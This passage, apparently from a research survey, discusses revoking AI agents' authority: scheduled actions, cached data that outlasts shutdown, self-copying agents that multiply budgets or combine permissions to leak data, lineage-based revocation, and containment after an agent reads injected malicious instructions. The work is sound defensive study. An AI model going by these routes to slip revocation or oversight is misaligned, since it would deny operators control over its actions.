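| Operator's action | What happened to the scheduled action |
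|---|---|
| Cancellation only | accepted in both cases |
| Cancellation and a cut | accepted in the only case |
| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | rejected in both cases |

These results support the distinction between the cut and the fence. A separate program also rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. The "actions" were only records in a local test system, and no email, payment or agent service was involved. The tests show that the prototype follows its rules, but not that outside providers would supply the necessary evidence.

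Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast access to its source, so an agent may still have a copy of customer records after a complete shutdown.

### Agents that copy or replace themselves

An agent that can rewrite or copy itself may create new holders of authority without anyone intending to grant more authority. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and run one process. It makes two modified copies of itself. Each copy passes a check against the original limits, but together they can spend 200 units and run two processes.

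Copies can also combine their permissions. If one copy is allowed to read sensitive data and another is allowed to send messages outside the company, together they may be able to leak the data, although nobody authorized any agent to do that.

Their solution treats every version of an agent as a new principal, with its own number and a recorded parent, even if its code is identical to an earlier version. The system handles the different kinds of change as follows:

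- When a new version replaces an old one, the system stops the old version and activates the new one in a single step, so they never have authority at the same time.
- When an agent splits into copies, they share whatever is left of its budget. If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, two copies might receive 40 and 30.
- When someone restores an earlier version, it gets a new number and needs a new authorization. Spent money and revoked permissions do not come back with the old code.

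Revoking a version's authority also invalidates every later version that depends on it. This includes a copy that was offline at the time, because the resource checks its ancestry when the copy next makes a request.

These records make it easier to decide whether a prohibition against A should cover its copies. H can use the separate identifiers and recorded ancestry to stop one copy or all of A's descendants. But if B creates a new agent, G, from A's code and memory, G's authority comes from B, so revoking A's authority does not affect G. By design, the system does not treat two agents as the same principal just because they have the same code.

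Each version gets its authority from exactly one parent, so the model cannot represent a shared agent like E. Zhu and Wang leave merging authority from several parents outside their core system.

Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, each run in two ways. In a small compatibility test, they also tried it with one modified agent from each of two public self-modifying systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The prototype does not verify who is calling it, so the results don't cover an agent that steals another's identity.

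### Where these systems fit in the classification

Three of the systems have similar places on the four dimensions:

| System | Propagation | Dominance | Resilience | Grant dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VERA* | global | weak | delete, since a new grant can restore authority | the grantor's organization must sign the revocation |
| Heartbeat credentials | global, if the resource checks every level | does not arise, because each agent has one parent | closest to a weak negative, since new heartbeats restore the children | a parent can stop its heartbeats, and an operator can stop the parent |
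| Root-scoped quiescence | global, but work can switch to other authority | no difference between weak and strong, because everything under the retired source loses its support | delete, since new authority requires a new grant | whoever controls the source |

The table leaves out most of what distinguishes these systems, because the classification compares the graph before and after a change it treats as instantaneous. It puts a revocation that takes a second in the same class as one that takes an hour. It also does not distinguish a resource that rejects requests when it cannot get current information from one that continues to accept them. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) makes rejection the default when required security information is missing or out of date, whereas a UCAN resource that has lost contact with the network may continue to accept a revoked certificate.

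Extra nodes in the graph could represent some of the missing properties. If D's scheduled payment had its own node and a grant from D, a global revocation would reach it, and the payment service could check the grant again before paying. A copy of A could have a node below A. Extra nodes would not represent a shared budget, because a grant in the classification has no amount. Delay and the treatment of missing information are even harder to add, since they depend on the resource and not on who granted what to whom. No revocation scheme affects access that an agent has obtained outside the grant graph.

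Khan and Syed also allow the effects of a security problem to travel up the chain, whereas propagation in the 2001 classification only goes from grantors to recipients. If F, which received its authority from D, reads a document containing malicious instructions, their system may restrict what D can do with the affected work. D's unrelated work can continue.

The system can do this without revoking D's permission. It distinguishes the authority D has received from the part D may currently use, and it can confine risky operations to a restricted environment. This would give H an option between leaving D alone and suspending it. The proposal is a model with worked examples and includes no measurements of how often it would stop an attack or interrupt legitimate work.
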